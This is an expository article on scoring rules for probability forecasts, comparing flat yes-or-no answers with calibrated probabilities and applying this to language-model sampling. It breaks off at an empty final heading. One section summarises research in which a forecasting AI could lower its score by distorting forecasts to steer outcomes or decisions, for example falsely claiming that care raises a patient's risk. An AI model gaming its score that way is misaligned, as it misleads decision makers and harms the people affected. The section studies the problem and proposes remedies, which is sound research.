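# Calibration and the scoring of predictions: why a deterministic answer is a poor forecast under a proper scoring rule

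## Forecasts, deterministic answers and calibration

Forecast verification is the branch of statistics that judges predictions once the outcomes are known. It developed largely among meteorologists, who issue predictions every day and soon learn how they turned out. Its methods apply to any statement whose truth someone can later check, including the answers of a language model, a program that produces text. The basic tool is the *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a prediction and an outcome into a number. Before applying the formula, people must agree on what the prediction was, which is not always obvious.

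Suppose two people are asked whether it will rain tomorrow, and one answers "yes" and the other "80%". The question has two possible *outcomes*, rain and no rain, assuming everyone agrees on the place, the hours and how much water counts as rain. A *forecast* assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and these probabilities add up to one. "80%" is a forecast because it assigns 0.8 to rain and, implicitly, 0.2 to no rain. "Yes" gives no probability, and meteorologists call such a prediction deterministic. *David B. Stephenson's proposed classification scheme for forecasts* separates deterministic forecasts, which predict a single value, from probabilistic ones, which predict a distribution over all possible values.

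If tomorrow is dry, a forecast of "yes" for rain was wrong, but a forecast of "80%" was not, because it allowed a one in five chance of dry weather. The second speaker has still made commitments, including about betting, even though the answer can look evasive. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), describes an approach going back to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, in which your probability for an event determines which bets on it you would regard as fair. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if it rains and nothing otherwise. Its *expected value* is the average of the possible payments, each weighted by its probability. For the second speaker, this is 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $0, or 80 cents, so that speaker should be willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price.

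A speaker who is certain of rain should regard a dollar as the fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains. The buyer then gets the dollar back if it rains and loses it otherwise. Dawid notes that some theorists refuse to call a bet fair if it can lose but never win. On their view, nobody should give probability zero to something possible, or probability one to something that could fail to happen. The statistician Dennis Lindley named this Cromwell's rule. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, traces the name to Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Scottish army, before the battle of Dunbar, to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

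A *deterministic answer* puts probability one on a single outcome. Forecasts such as "yes" are usually scored this way, whether or not the speaker meant to claim certainty. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, takes "rain today" to imply a probability of 1 that it will rain and 0 that it will not, and describes such statements as completely confident probability forecasts. This convention is convenient because it puts "yes" and "80%" on the same scale, but it is open to dispute. A committee of the US National Academies defined a deterministic forecast as a single prediction with no information about its uncertainty. On that reading, the probability behind "yes" is missing rather than equal to one.

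### Calibration

The other commitment behind "80%" concerns the speaker's record. It takes many days to show whether 80% was a good number. Dawid imagines a weather forecaster who states a probability of rain every day for a very long time. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rained on 30% of the days when he said 30%, and if the same agreement holds for every other number he uses. *Calibration* is this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, which meteorologists often call reliability.

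The table follows three imaginary forecasters through the same 100 days, on 35 of which it rained.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Graded | 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Graded | 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Base rate | 35% | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| Yes or no | 0% ("no") | 70 | 11 | 16% |
| Yes or no | 100% ("yes") | 30 | 24 | 80% |

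The graded forecaster is perfectly calibrated on this record, but such an exact match is unlikely even when the forecast probabilities are correct. If the chance of rain were 30% on each of twenty independent days, exactly six would be wet only about 19% of the time. Dawid therefore defines calibration over a "conceptually infinite" sequence, and anyone assessing a real record has to allow for chance.

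The twenty days at 30% need not resemble one another beyond having the same forecast. Some may have had a front approaching from the west and others a chance of afternoon storms. Nor does anyone have to know the "true" probability of rain on a given Tuesday, a notion that Dawid doubts has much practical meaning. The number expresses the forecaster's degree of belief, given the information available, and we check these beliefs by comparing many forecasts with their outcomes.

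Most of Dawid's paper concerns what forecasters must believe about their own calibration. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are *coherent*, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, and he learns each day's weather before forecasting the next. Suppose also that someone selects days for checking, by any method that uses only what was known before each day's weather arrived. Dawid proved that the forecaster must believe with probability one that, if the number of selected days grows without limit, the gap between the average stated probability and the frequency of rain on those days shrinks to zero. He must therefore be certain of being calibrated in the long run, however bad his record so far. Dawid considered this destructive for the theory of coherence, since real forecasters are rarely that good and no sensible one would be so sure. It is also a reason to judge forecasts by outcomes,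 because a forecaster's own confidence in his probabilities is poor evidence for them.

### Resolution and overconfidence

The second forecaster in the table says 35% every day, which is the *base rate*, or overall frequency of rain. Meteorologists call this the climatological frequency. This forecaster is also calibrated. Dawid warns, citing this case, that calibration alone does not make forecasts good. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, observes that the base rate is always a reliable forecast, although few people would call it informative. Someone deciding whether to hold a picnic on Saturday would learn no more from it than from a climate table.

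The base-rate forecaster lacks *resolution*, the extent to which a forecaster's probabilities separate the cases where the event happens from those where it does not. Brown describes it as how well the observations are sorted among the different forecasts. The graded forecaster sorted the 100 days into groups where it rained 10%, 30% and 80% of the time, while the base-rate forecaster left them all in one group. Testing calibration on a subset of the days can sometimes reveal the difference. If wet days come in spells, it will rain on more than 35% of the days that follow a wet one, so a forecaster who always says 35% will be miscalibrated on those days despite being calibrated overall. Dawid makes the same point about forecasts that settle down to a constant frequency.

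Forecasts can also have resolution without calibration. The American statistician L. J. Savage discussed an extreme case in a 1971 paper. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, quotes the paper's last section at length and comments on it. Savage's "perfect fool" is an expert who always gives a very small probability to what actually happens and to nothing else. Anyone who knew this could invert the forecasts and find them as useful as an omniscient adviser's, but nobody should adopt the fool's probabilities as their own.

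The yes-or-no forecaster in the table is a milder and much more common case. The answers have some resolution, since it rained on 80% of the "yes" days and 16% of the "no" days. Under the convention, however, they are 100 claims made with complete certainty, of which 83 were true (24 wet days called wet and 59 dry days called dry). *Overconfidence* means stating probabilities higher than the frequency with which the claims turn out true, and here the excess is 17 percentage points.

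The flat answers also discard information, because the days that the graded forecaster put at 10% and those at 30% both become "no". Consider a farmer who loses $1,000 if rain reaches uncovered hay and who can cover it for $200 a day. At a 10% chance of rain, the expected loss from leaving the hay uncovered is $100, which is less than the cost of covering it. At 30% the expected loss is $300, so covering the hay is worthwhile. Over the twenty days at 30%, a farmer who trusted "no" would have lost $6,000 to rain, while covering the hay every day would have cost $4,000. Weather services publish probabilities to support decisions like this. NOAA (2025), the American agency that includes the National Weather Service, reports that its users require probabilistic information for decisions based on risk.

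### Answers to factual questions

People give probabilities for settled facts as well as for future events such as tomorrow's weather. Dawid recalls studies of calibration that dealt with the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and the population of the USSR. The freezing point of mercury is fixed, so the uncertainty is about whether a particular person has it right.

A factual answer can be treated as a forecast of the event "this answer is correct". Suppose someone says they are 70% sure that mercury freezes at −39 °C, to the nearest degree. Their forecast puts probability 0.7 on the answer being correct and 0.3 on it being wrong. The 0.7 describes the person's knowledge, so a chemist might give the same answer with 99% confidence. Both people could be well calibrated if about 70% of the first person's 70% answers and about 99% of the chemist's 99% answers are right.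 If the first person says only "−39 °C", the forecast puts probability 1 on being correct, by the convention for flat answers.

Such a record pools questions that have nothing in common except the person answering them. Suppose someone estimates many quantities, each time naming a figure they think is equally likely to be too high or too low, and 80% of the true values turn out to be above the figures named. Over a long list, such a lopsided result would be almost impossible if the errors were independent, like coin tosses. Dawid reports Harrison's 1977 conclusion that the errors are related because the same person made all the guesses, even when the subjects are as unrelated as the Eiffel Tower and mercury.

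Probabilities about settled facts are easier to score than many predictions because the answer can be looked up. Savage gave the example of a geologist who advises a company on where to drill for oil. If the geologist advises against drilling and the company follows the advice, nobody finds out whether the oil was there, so the geologist's probability can't be scored. Similarly, a surgeon's probability that an operation will succeed can't be scored if the surgeon decides not to operate.

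### Origins

Weather forecasters were discussing how to state their confidence in numbers by 1906, and for decades they also argued over how to grade one another. The argument mattered because, as Brier had seen at the US Weather Bureau, a badly designed grading system tempts forecasters to announce whatever scores well instead of what they expect. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed a score for probability forecasts that removed this temptation. He warned that a forecaster who tried to beat it by forecasting "only zeros and unities", without the skill to justify them, was fooling only himself. Colleagues at the Bureau tried the score on experimental rain forecasts for six-hour periods. Some objected at first, which Brier attributed mostly to misunderstanding or to their disillusionment at finding how seldom they could forecast rain with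 much confidence.

In a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, published the next year as *Rational Decisions*, the British statistician I. J. Good suggested a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and noted a connection with information theory. Savage's 1971 paper discussed the family of scoring rules under which people expect to score best by reporting the probabilities they actually hold. Statisticians now call these rules *proper*, and Savage credited Brier with the earliest known reference to them. Savage wanted doctors, lawyers and geologists to follow the meteorologists' example, and headed one part of his discussion "Yes, No, or Maybe is not enough". Sono adds that Savage attached great importance to using the rules in schools, as a refinement of the multiple-choice test.

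### How a language model produces an answer

All of these writers had human experts in mind. Bröcker points out that a scoring rule applies in the same way whether a person or a machine produced the probabilities, and many modern forecasting systems do produce probabilities. Weather services now run ensembles, sets of forecasts that together give a range of possible future states of the atmosphere, and use the spread to quantify the uncertainty.

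Language models also calculate probabilities, but users usually do not see them. The model computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. The software then picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives 70% to "Canberra", 25% to "Sydney" and 5% to everything else. If the software picks "Canberra", the reader sees a flat statement without the 70%. That 70% is also a probability for the next word, which need not match how often answers of this kind are correct.

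The word "deterministic" can mislead here, because programmers also use it for software that gives the same output every time it runs. A model that draws words at random may answer "Canberra" on one run and "Sydney" on the next, but under the convention each is a deterministic answer because it puts probability one on a single city. A program that always answers "80%" to the question about rain is deterministic in the programmers' sense, but its answer is a forecast.

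## Choosing a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities

Once "yes" and "80%" are both written as probabilities, a scoring rule can grade them, and a forecaster who knows the rule can work out which answer has the best expected score. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability p and announces q. The rule assigns one loss if it rains and another if it stays dry, so the expected loss is p times the first plus (1 − p) times the second. The rule is *proper* if announcing q = p minimizes the expected loss for every p, and *strictly proper* if no other announcement does equally well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that Winkler and Murphy apparently coined the term "proper" in 1968.

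The same inequality holds when the true chance takes the place of the forecaster's belief, so a strictly proper rule also rewards accuracy. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) describe two forecasters, Alice and Babur, who both say what they believe about a long series of similar events, but only Alice's probability matches the true chance. Under a strictly proper rule, Alice will have the better average score in the long run.

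### Three strictly proper rules

The Brier score charges (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. The expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the announcement. The second is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, which proves that the rule is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a loss of 0.21 from saying so and 0.22 from saying 80%. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so small departures from honesty are very cheap: being one point off adds 0.0001. (Brier's own formula adds up the squared differences for both outcomes, which doubles all these figures and leaves the rankings alone.)

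The log score charges −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not, so the expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope as q changes is

(q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the expected loss is lowest when the announced probability q equals the believed probability p. Misreporting increases the expected loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). Developers also use the log score to train language models, which learn to minimize the same loss when predicting the next piece of text.

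The *spherical score* is the probability given to what happened, divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²), with the sign changed so that lower is better. Geometry shows why it rewards honesty. Suppose the belief is an arrow from the origin to the point (p, 1 − p) and the forecast is an arrow from the origin to (q, 1 − q). Dividing by the square root scales the forecast's arrow to length one, so its tip lies on a circle, or on a sphere if there are more outcomes. The expected loss is then minus the length of the belief's arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is lowest when the arrows point the same way, which happens only when q = p, because each pair of coordinates adds up to one.

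### The convex curve behind every proper rule

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and the same kind of graph describes them all. It is easier to draw with rewards, which are losses with the sign changed. The horizontal axis is the forecaster's belief p that the event will happen, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the expected reward. For a fixed announcement, such as 90%, the expected reward is a straight line, because it equals p times the reward when the event happens plus (1 − p) times the reward when it does not. The line's height is the first reward at the right-hand edge and the second at the left-hand edge.

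Every announcement has its own line. A forecaster who always chooses the best announcement for their belief follows the upper edge of these lines. This edge is always *convex*, meaning that it curves upward like a hanging chain. If the rule is proper, the best announcement for a belief of 90% is 90%, so the line for 90% is tangent to the curve at 0.9 and never rises above it.

Conversely, any convex curve gives a proper rule. The rewards for announcing q are the heights where the tangent at q meets the two edges of the graph. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it only once and the rule is strictly proper.

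The same drawing shows the expected loss from misreporting. If someone believes 70% but says 90%, their expected score falls by the vertical gap at 0.7 between the curve and the tangent drawn at 0.9. For the Brier score, the curve is p² − p, which is −0.21 at 0.7, and the tangent's height there is −0.25. The gap is 0.04, the square of the 0.2 difference between the stated probability and the belief.

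McCarthy characterized the proper rules for a finite number of outcomes in 1956. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces this result through Hendrickson and Buehler in 1971 to its complete form in Gneiting and Raftery. Savage's 1971 paper gave the representation that is now often named after him. With more than two outcomes, the curve becomes a surface and the tangents become planes, but the argument is the same. *Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts* (2025) derives the general case in a few lines from the fact that expected reward is linear in the belief.

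### Rules that reward something else

Many natural ways of grading forecasts fail the test. Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, is a borderline case. Applied to probabilities, it counts a forecast as right if the outcome given the highest probability happens. A forecaster who believes an outcome has a 70% chance therefore expects to be right 70% of the time whether they say 51%, 70% or 100%. No other forecast has a higher expected score than the honest one, so Gneiting and Raftery class the rule as proper but not strictly proper. Its curve is a V with its point at 50%, and all forecasts on the same side of the V earn the same score, so forecasters have no incentive either to claim certainty or to avoid it.

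Absolute error does give a reason to claim it. The loss is the plain distance between q and the outcome, 1 − q if the event happens and q if it does not. In expectation this is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p)

For any belief above 50%, the factor 1 − 2p is negative, so raising q always lowers the expected loss and the best announcement is 1. For any belief below 50%, the best announcement is 0. A forecaster who believes 70% expects to lose 0.42 by announcing 70% and 0.30 by announcing 100%. The linear score, a reward equal to the probability given to what happened, has the same defect. Doubling that probability and subtracting the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities fixes it. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, lists the result as the "proper linear score". For yes-or-no questions, it differs from the Brier score only in scale, sign and an added constant.

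Statisticians have themselves published a criterion that rewards false certainty. It is used to choose between models that predict a number, and it adds the squared error of the average prediction to the variance the model states, which penalizes both being wrong and being vague. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the best strategy is to state no variance and put all the probability on a single value, because the stated variance can only add to the total.

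A recent test of language models contains another improper rule. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, put 200 mathematics and reasoning questions to four models. After each answer they asked the model how confident it was on a scale from 1 to 100. A model that stated confidence x gained x points if its answer was right and lost x points if it was wrong. With a probability p of being right, the expected gain is

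px − (1 − p)x = x(2p − 1)

This is linear in x, just as the expected absolute error was linear in q, so anyone with a better than even chance of being right should say 100, and anyone with a worse than even chance should say 1. The last column of the table gives the total each model would have earned by always saying "100", calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Right answers of 200 | Total points | Total from always saying "100" |
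|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 13,795 | 13,800 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 8,543 | 6,600 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 7,876 | 6,200 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | −1,785 | −5,400 |

Gemini's total, the highest of the four, comes from its high accuracy and is no evidence that its confidences carried information. A program that printed "100" after each of Gemini's answers would have scored slightly better. Saadat and Nemzer nevertheless took the total as evidence that Gemini generally gave higher confidence to its right answers. GPT-5.2 gained about 1,900 points from varying its confidences, and Claude gained about 1,700. Llama would have lost only 54 points by reporting "1" throughout. The question to the models did not mention points, so they had no incentive to exaggerate. But a developer who trained a model to raise this score would be teaching it to report 100 whenever it was more likely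 right than wrong.

### Brier or log

The Brier and log scores are proper, unlike absolute error and the plus-or-minus rule, and in practice the choice is usually between these two. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question never exceeds 1, while the log score has no upper limit. Someone who gives probability zero to an event that then happens has an infinite log loss, and therefore an infinite average, however good their other forecasts are. Critics regard this as excessive. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, replies that forecasters shouldn't give zero to possible events, which is Cromwell's rule. That reply is less fair to a forecaster who merely said "no" and had a zero assigned by convention than to one who chose the number, so a record full of flat yes-or-no answers is better graded with the Brier score.

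The log score also gives more weight to rare events than the Brier score does. Gneiting and Raftery describe a theorem by Schervish that treats a proper rule as a weighted average over many users of the forecast, each of whom acts when the probability passes a certain threshold. The farmer who can protect $1,000 of hay for $200 has a threshold of 20%. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights a threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a user who acts at 1% counts about 25 times as much as one who acts at 50%.

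Suppose a flood has a 1% chance and the forecaster says 0.01%. Under the Brier score, this mistake adds about 0.0001 to the expected loss, exactly as much as saying 49.01% about the toss of a fair coin. Under the log score, the flood mistake adds 0.036 and the coin mistake adds 0.0002. People who have to prepare for floods will probably find the log score more suitable, because they too would consider the flood mistake much worse.

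With three or more possible outcomes, another difference appears. The log score depends only on the probability given to what happened, a property called *locality*, and it is essentially the only proper rule that does. To see why, suppose the reward is some function F of that one probability. At an honest report, shifting a sliver of probability from one outcome to another must bring no expected gain, so p times the slope of F at p has to be the same for every outcome. When there are at least three outcomes, this can hold for all beliefs only if the slope is proportional to 1/p, and that makes F a logarithm. (With two outcomes the question doesn't arise, since saying 70% for rain already fixes 30% for dry.)

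The Brier score, by contrast, also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability. In a three-way election won by A, compare a forecast of 50% for A, 50% for B and nothing for C with one of 45%, 27.5% and 27.5%. The first gave the winner a higher probability, but its Brier score, summed over the candidates, is worse, at 0.50 against 0.45. Du finds such rankings hard to defend and recommends that every evaluation include the log score. The case for the log score is weaker for quantities such as temperature, where a forecast that was one degree out deserves more credit than one that was ten degrees out. Gneiting and Raftery note that atmospheric scientists have argued for rules that reward near misses, which a local rule cannot do. They also describe a problem with the log score at a 2005 forecasting challenge, where entrants stated a probability density, a curve that can be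 arbitrarily tall if it is narrow enough. This gave entrants an incentive to put artificial spikes on the particular values that the data could take.

Propriety guarantees that the honest report is best, but it doesn't determine how a rule scores honest forecasters who are mistaken. Machete studied this by comparing pairs of forecasts that miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions. The table gives the expected loss when the true chance is 70%.

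| Announcement | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.220 | 0.632 | −0.749 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.611 | −0.762 |
| 80% | 0.220 | 0.639 | −0.752 |

The Brier score is the same for both errors. The log score is lower for 60%, the forecast closer to even odds, and the spherical score is lower for 80%. Machete proved that the log score gives the better score to the more uncertain of two forecasts, and the spherical score to the less uncertain one, whenever the forecasts of a yes-or-no event err by the same amount in opposite directions.

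As a result, the Brier and log scores can rank two forecasters in opposite orders. Suppose an event has a true chance of 90%, and one forecaster says 99% while the other says 80%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.098 and 0.100, so the bolder forecaster narrowly wins. Their expected log scores are 0.47 and 0.36, so the cautious one clearly wins. The bolder forecaster is closer to the truth in percentage points but puts the chance of the event not happening at 1% when it is really 10%. If one forecaster had the correct probability, every strictly proper rule would rank that forecaster first in expectation. As Du stresses, these disagreements therefore arise only among imperfect forecasters, though in practice forecasters are nearly always imperfect.

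Machete concludes that choosing a rule means deciding which departures from the truth one prefers. He recommends the log score for droughts in Britain, because water companies that underestimate the risk may run short. He recommends the spherical score for extreme inflation, because an exaggerated forecast could set off panic buying. For a general comparison, it seems sensible to calculate both the Brier and the log score. If they disagree, it makes sense to look at the forecasts near 0 and 1, where the two rules differ most.

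### When honesty stops paying

The proofs above assume that the forecaster wants the best expected score. That assumption fails for a contestant who is paid only for coming first, and it may fail for a risk-averse forecaster who is paid in money. Machete cites a 2007 comparison by Bickel in which risk-averse forecasters departed least from their honest probabilities under the log score, though Machete doubts that this settles the choice of rule.

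The proofs also assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. It holds for settled facts, such as the freezing point of mercury, but can fail when people act on the forecast. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers down other roads, and a forecast of a rising epidemic can prompt measures that stop it.

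The Brier score can reward a dishonest forecast when announcing it changes the event's probability. If p is the true probability and q is the forecast, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Normally the forecaster controls only the second term. If the announcement can move p, the forecaster can also reduce the first term by pushing p towards 0 or 1. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analysed this problem in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is out. Suppose that 80% is the only such forecast, and that every ten points added to the announcement raise the true chance by two. Saying 80% gives an expected loss of 0.16. Saying 90% gives the lowest possible expected loss, 0.154, even though it raises the true chance to only 82% and is therefore eight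 points too high.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper rule has this problem for some forms of influence. If the rule is smooth and the influence is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is 0% or 100%. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. On the assumed response curve, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting chance of a run. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% both have an expected loss of 0.09, so the forecaster has no reason to choose the one that makes a run less likely. Forecasting a run as certain makes its true chance 94.6% and gives the lowest expected loss of all, 0.054, so in this case a strictly proper rule rewards a deterministic answer.

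For yes-or-no events, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as one likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. However, the stakes then vary enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying a human expert millions of dollars for precision near two thirds and a few cents near one half. They also proved that with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest. They suggest changing what the forecaster optimizes instead. The forecaster chooses the best forecast while treating the outcome's probability as fixed, updates that probability, and repeats. Under suitable conditions, this process settles on an honest forecast.

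Another remedy is to ask what would happen under each possible decision. The forecast then no longer influences the event it describes, but it can still influence the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hypothetical intensive care unit where patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the forecaster honestly reported both figures, the patients would get the care and the expected Brier score would be 0.16. If the forecaster instead claimed that extra care raises the risk above 90%, the unit would withhold it. The false claim would never be tested, and only the honest 90% forecast would be scored. The expected score would improve to 0.09, because death without care is easier to predict than survival with it.

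Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and grading each on its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the unit toward a predictable decision then helps every forecaster equally, so none gains by it, and a forecaster who misleads can lose to one who tells the truth. Hudson proved that, under suitable decision rules, the decision maker takes the best decision in every equilibrium, meaning every situation where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. He also proved that, among rules that treat all outcomes and actions alike, only this kind of competition works. Both proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained neural networks with and without the competition. Without it, their forecasts for the actions taken kept improving, but accuracy over all actions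 fell sharply and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With it, both kinds of accuracy and the decision maker's results improved.

Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules fail for conditional forecasts if nothing is known about how the forecasts influence the decision. They propose removing the term that the forecaster is tempted to manipulate. In the expected Brier loss, this term is p(1 − p), where p is the true chance. Estimating it from the outcomes and subtracting it leaves only the squared gap between the forecast and p, so a forecaster gains nothing by making outcomes more predictable. The estimate requires at least two observed outcomes for each action taken, so the method is better suited to a hospital that treats many similar patients than to a one-off decision.

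## Calculating what a deterministic answer costs

When a forecast has no influence on the event, the price of unwarranted certainty takes one line of algebra. Suppose an event has probability p and someone answers "certainly yes". The Brier score charges nothing if the event happens and 1 if it does not, so the expected loss is 1 − p, the chance of being wrong. A forecaster who announces p expects to lose p(1 − p). The difference is

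(1 − p) − p(1 − p) = (1 − p)²

| Chance of the event | "Certainly yes" | Honest forecast | Excess | Always "50%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |

The excess in expected score shrinks quickly as the event becomes more likely. For a hundred events that each have a 95% chance, the expected total Brier score is 0.25 higher with flat answers than with honest forecasts, the same excess as for one flat answer about a coin toss. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) uses the 60% case to show that the two forecasts have the same accuracy but different expected Brier scores.

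The 100 days of rain forecasts from the first section show the same loss. The graded forecaster's average Brier score is 0.135, and the yes-or-no forecaster's is 0.170. More than half of the gap comes from the twenty days with a 30% chance of rain, when a flat "no" scores p², or 0.09, worse on average than a 30% forecast. The base-rate forecaster, who said 35% every day, scores 0.228. This is worse than the yes-or-no forecaster's score because the flat answers reflected some knowledge of the weather, while the 35% forecast, though honest, reflected very little.

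### The 75% break-even

Someone who says "50%" to every question loses 0.25 each time. A flat "yes" has an expected loss of 1 − p, where p is the answerer's probability that the answer is yes, so it does better than "50%" only if p exceeds 75%. Someone who is between 50% and 75% confident and answers with a flat "yes" therefore expects a worse score than someone who knows nothing about the question and says "50%".

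Yang and colleagues scored language models on 1,367 events from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The five models they highlight had Brier scores between 0.184 and 0.219. A forecaster who says only "yes" or "no" has a Brier score equal to their error rate, so they would have had to be right about 82% of the time to match the best of these models and 78% of the time to match the worst. Yang and colleagues give 0.25 as the score of a pure random guess, which is the score for saying "50%", but someone who tossed a coin and announced the result as a certainty would average 0.5.

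People sometimes give a deterministic answer because they don't know the exact probability, but even a rough estimate usually has a better expected score. If the probability is p, announcing q has an excess of (q − p)², which is smaller than the (1 − p)² for announcing certainty whenever q is closer to p than 1 is. For an event with an 80% chance, any forecast above 60% and below 100% has a better expected score than certainty.

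### Certainty under the log score

Under the log score, "certainly yes" has an infinite expected loss for every p below 1. An evaluator who wants a finite number has to replace the 1 with something slightly smaller. If the event has an 80% chance and the evaluator substitutes 99%, the expected loss is

−0.8 ln 0.99 − 0.2 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.93

An honest forecast would have an expected loss of 0.50, and a forecast of 50% would have one of 0.69. If the evaluator replaces 100% with 99.9% rather than 99%, the expected loss is 1.38, and each further nine adds 0.46. The result therefore depends heavily on an arbitrary choice by the evaluator. Under the Brier score, the substitution hardly matters, because the excess loss is 0.036 at 99% and 0.040 at 100%.

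Betting helps explain the infinite loss. In a game MacKay describes, you stake some of your money on an event, and your opponent doubles the stake if it happens and keeps it if it doesn't. If the event has an 80% chance, staking everything maximizes your expected money, which grows by a factor of 1.6 each round. But a single miss leaves you with nothing, and the chance of surviving twenty rounds is about 1%. Kelly betting instead maximizes the expected logarithm of your money. You stake a fraction 2p − 1 of it, where p is the event's probability, so here you stake 60%. MacKay shows that the logarithm then grows on average by the difference between the opponent's log loss and yours. The opponent's even odds imply a probability of 50%, so the average gain is 0.69 − 0.50, or 0.19 per round.

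### Answers drawn at random

So far, the deterministic answer has always been the more likely one. Language models often draw their words at random instead, and a setting called temperature controls the draw. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains that temperatures below one concentrate the probability on the most likely words, and that a temperature of zero always selects the most likely word.

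Consider a one-word answer at temperature one, and suppose that the model's probability p for "yes" is correct. The software writes "yes" with probability p, and that answer is wrong with probability 1 − p. It writes "no" with probability 1 − p, and that answer is wrong with probability p. If readers take either word as a certainty, the expected Brier loss is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

Drawing the answer at random, with "yes" having probability p, gives an expected loss of 2p(1 − p), twice the loss from reporting p honestly. If "yes" is the likelier answer, always naming it gives a loss of 1 − p, which is no larger than the random draw's loss because 2p is at least 1. At p = 80%, the expected loss is 0.16 for the honest report, 0.20 for always naming the likelier answer and 0.32 for the random draw. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum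 to one, so "yes" appears 94% of the time and the loss is about 0.24. At temperature one, a random answer has a lower expected loss than a constant forecast of 50% only if one of the two answers has a probability above 85%.

The random draw does worse because it adds its own error to the uncertainty about the world. At p = 80%, it is right 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). *p-less Sampling* (2025) proposes using this chance of being right as a cutoff, so that the software draws only from words at least that probable. Here, only "yes", at 80%, would remain.

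Longer answers complicate the comparison because the most likely wording may not give the most likely answer. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a text in which the most likely next word always has a probability of 45%. The chance of drawing the most likely word ten times in a row is then 0.03%. Many different texts can end in the same answer, so a better way to find the most likely answer is to sample many texts and take the most common final answer. Researchers call this majority voting or self-consistency.

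Majority voting helps less than the formula suggests if the model's probabilities are wrong. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had two small models answer each of 198 graduate-level science questions at least 64 times. Accuracy rose from 34.2% with a single draw to 36.9% with a vote of 64 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. Yet voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain that a vote converges on the model's most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong.

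Losses on individual questions don't prove that the probabilities were wrong, because even a perfectly calibrated model's most common answer is sometimes false. Llama's record is better evidence. Its most common answer was right only 28.6% of the time on the questions where its samples agreed most, which is less often than on the questions where they agreed least. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) reports a related problem, based on a comparison of eight methods of choosing words on six benchmarks. Methods and settings that produced more probable texts did not reliably produce more correct ones.

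### Several outcomes and quantities

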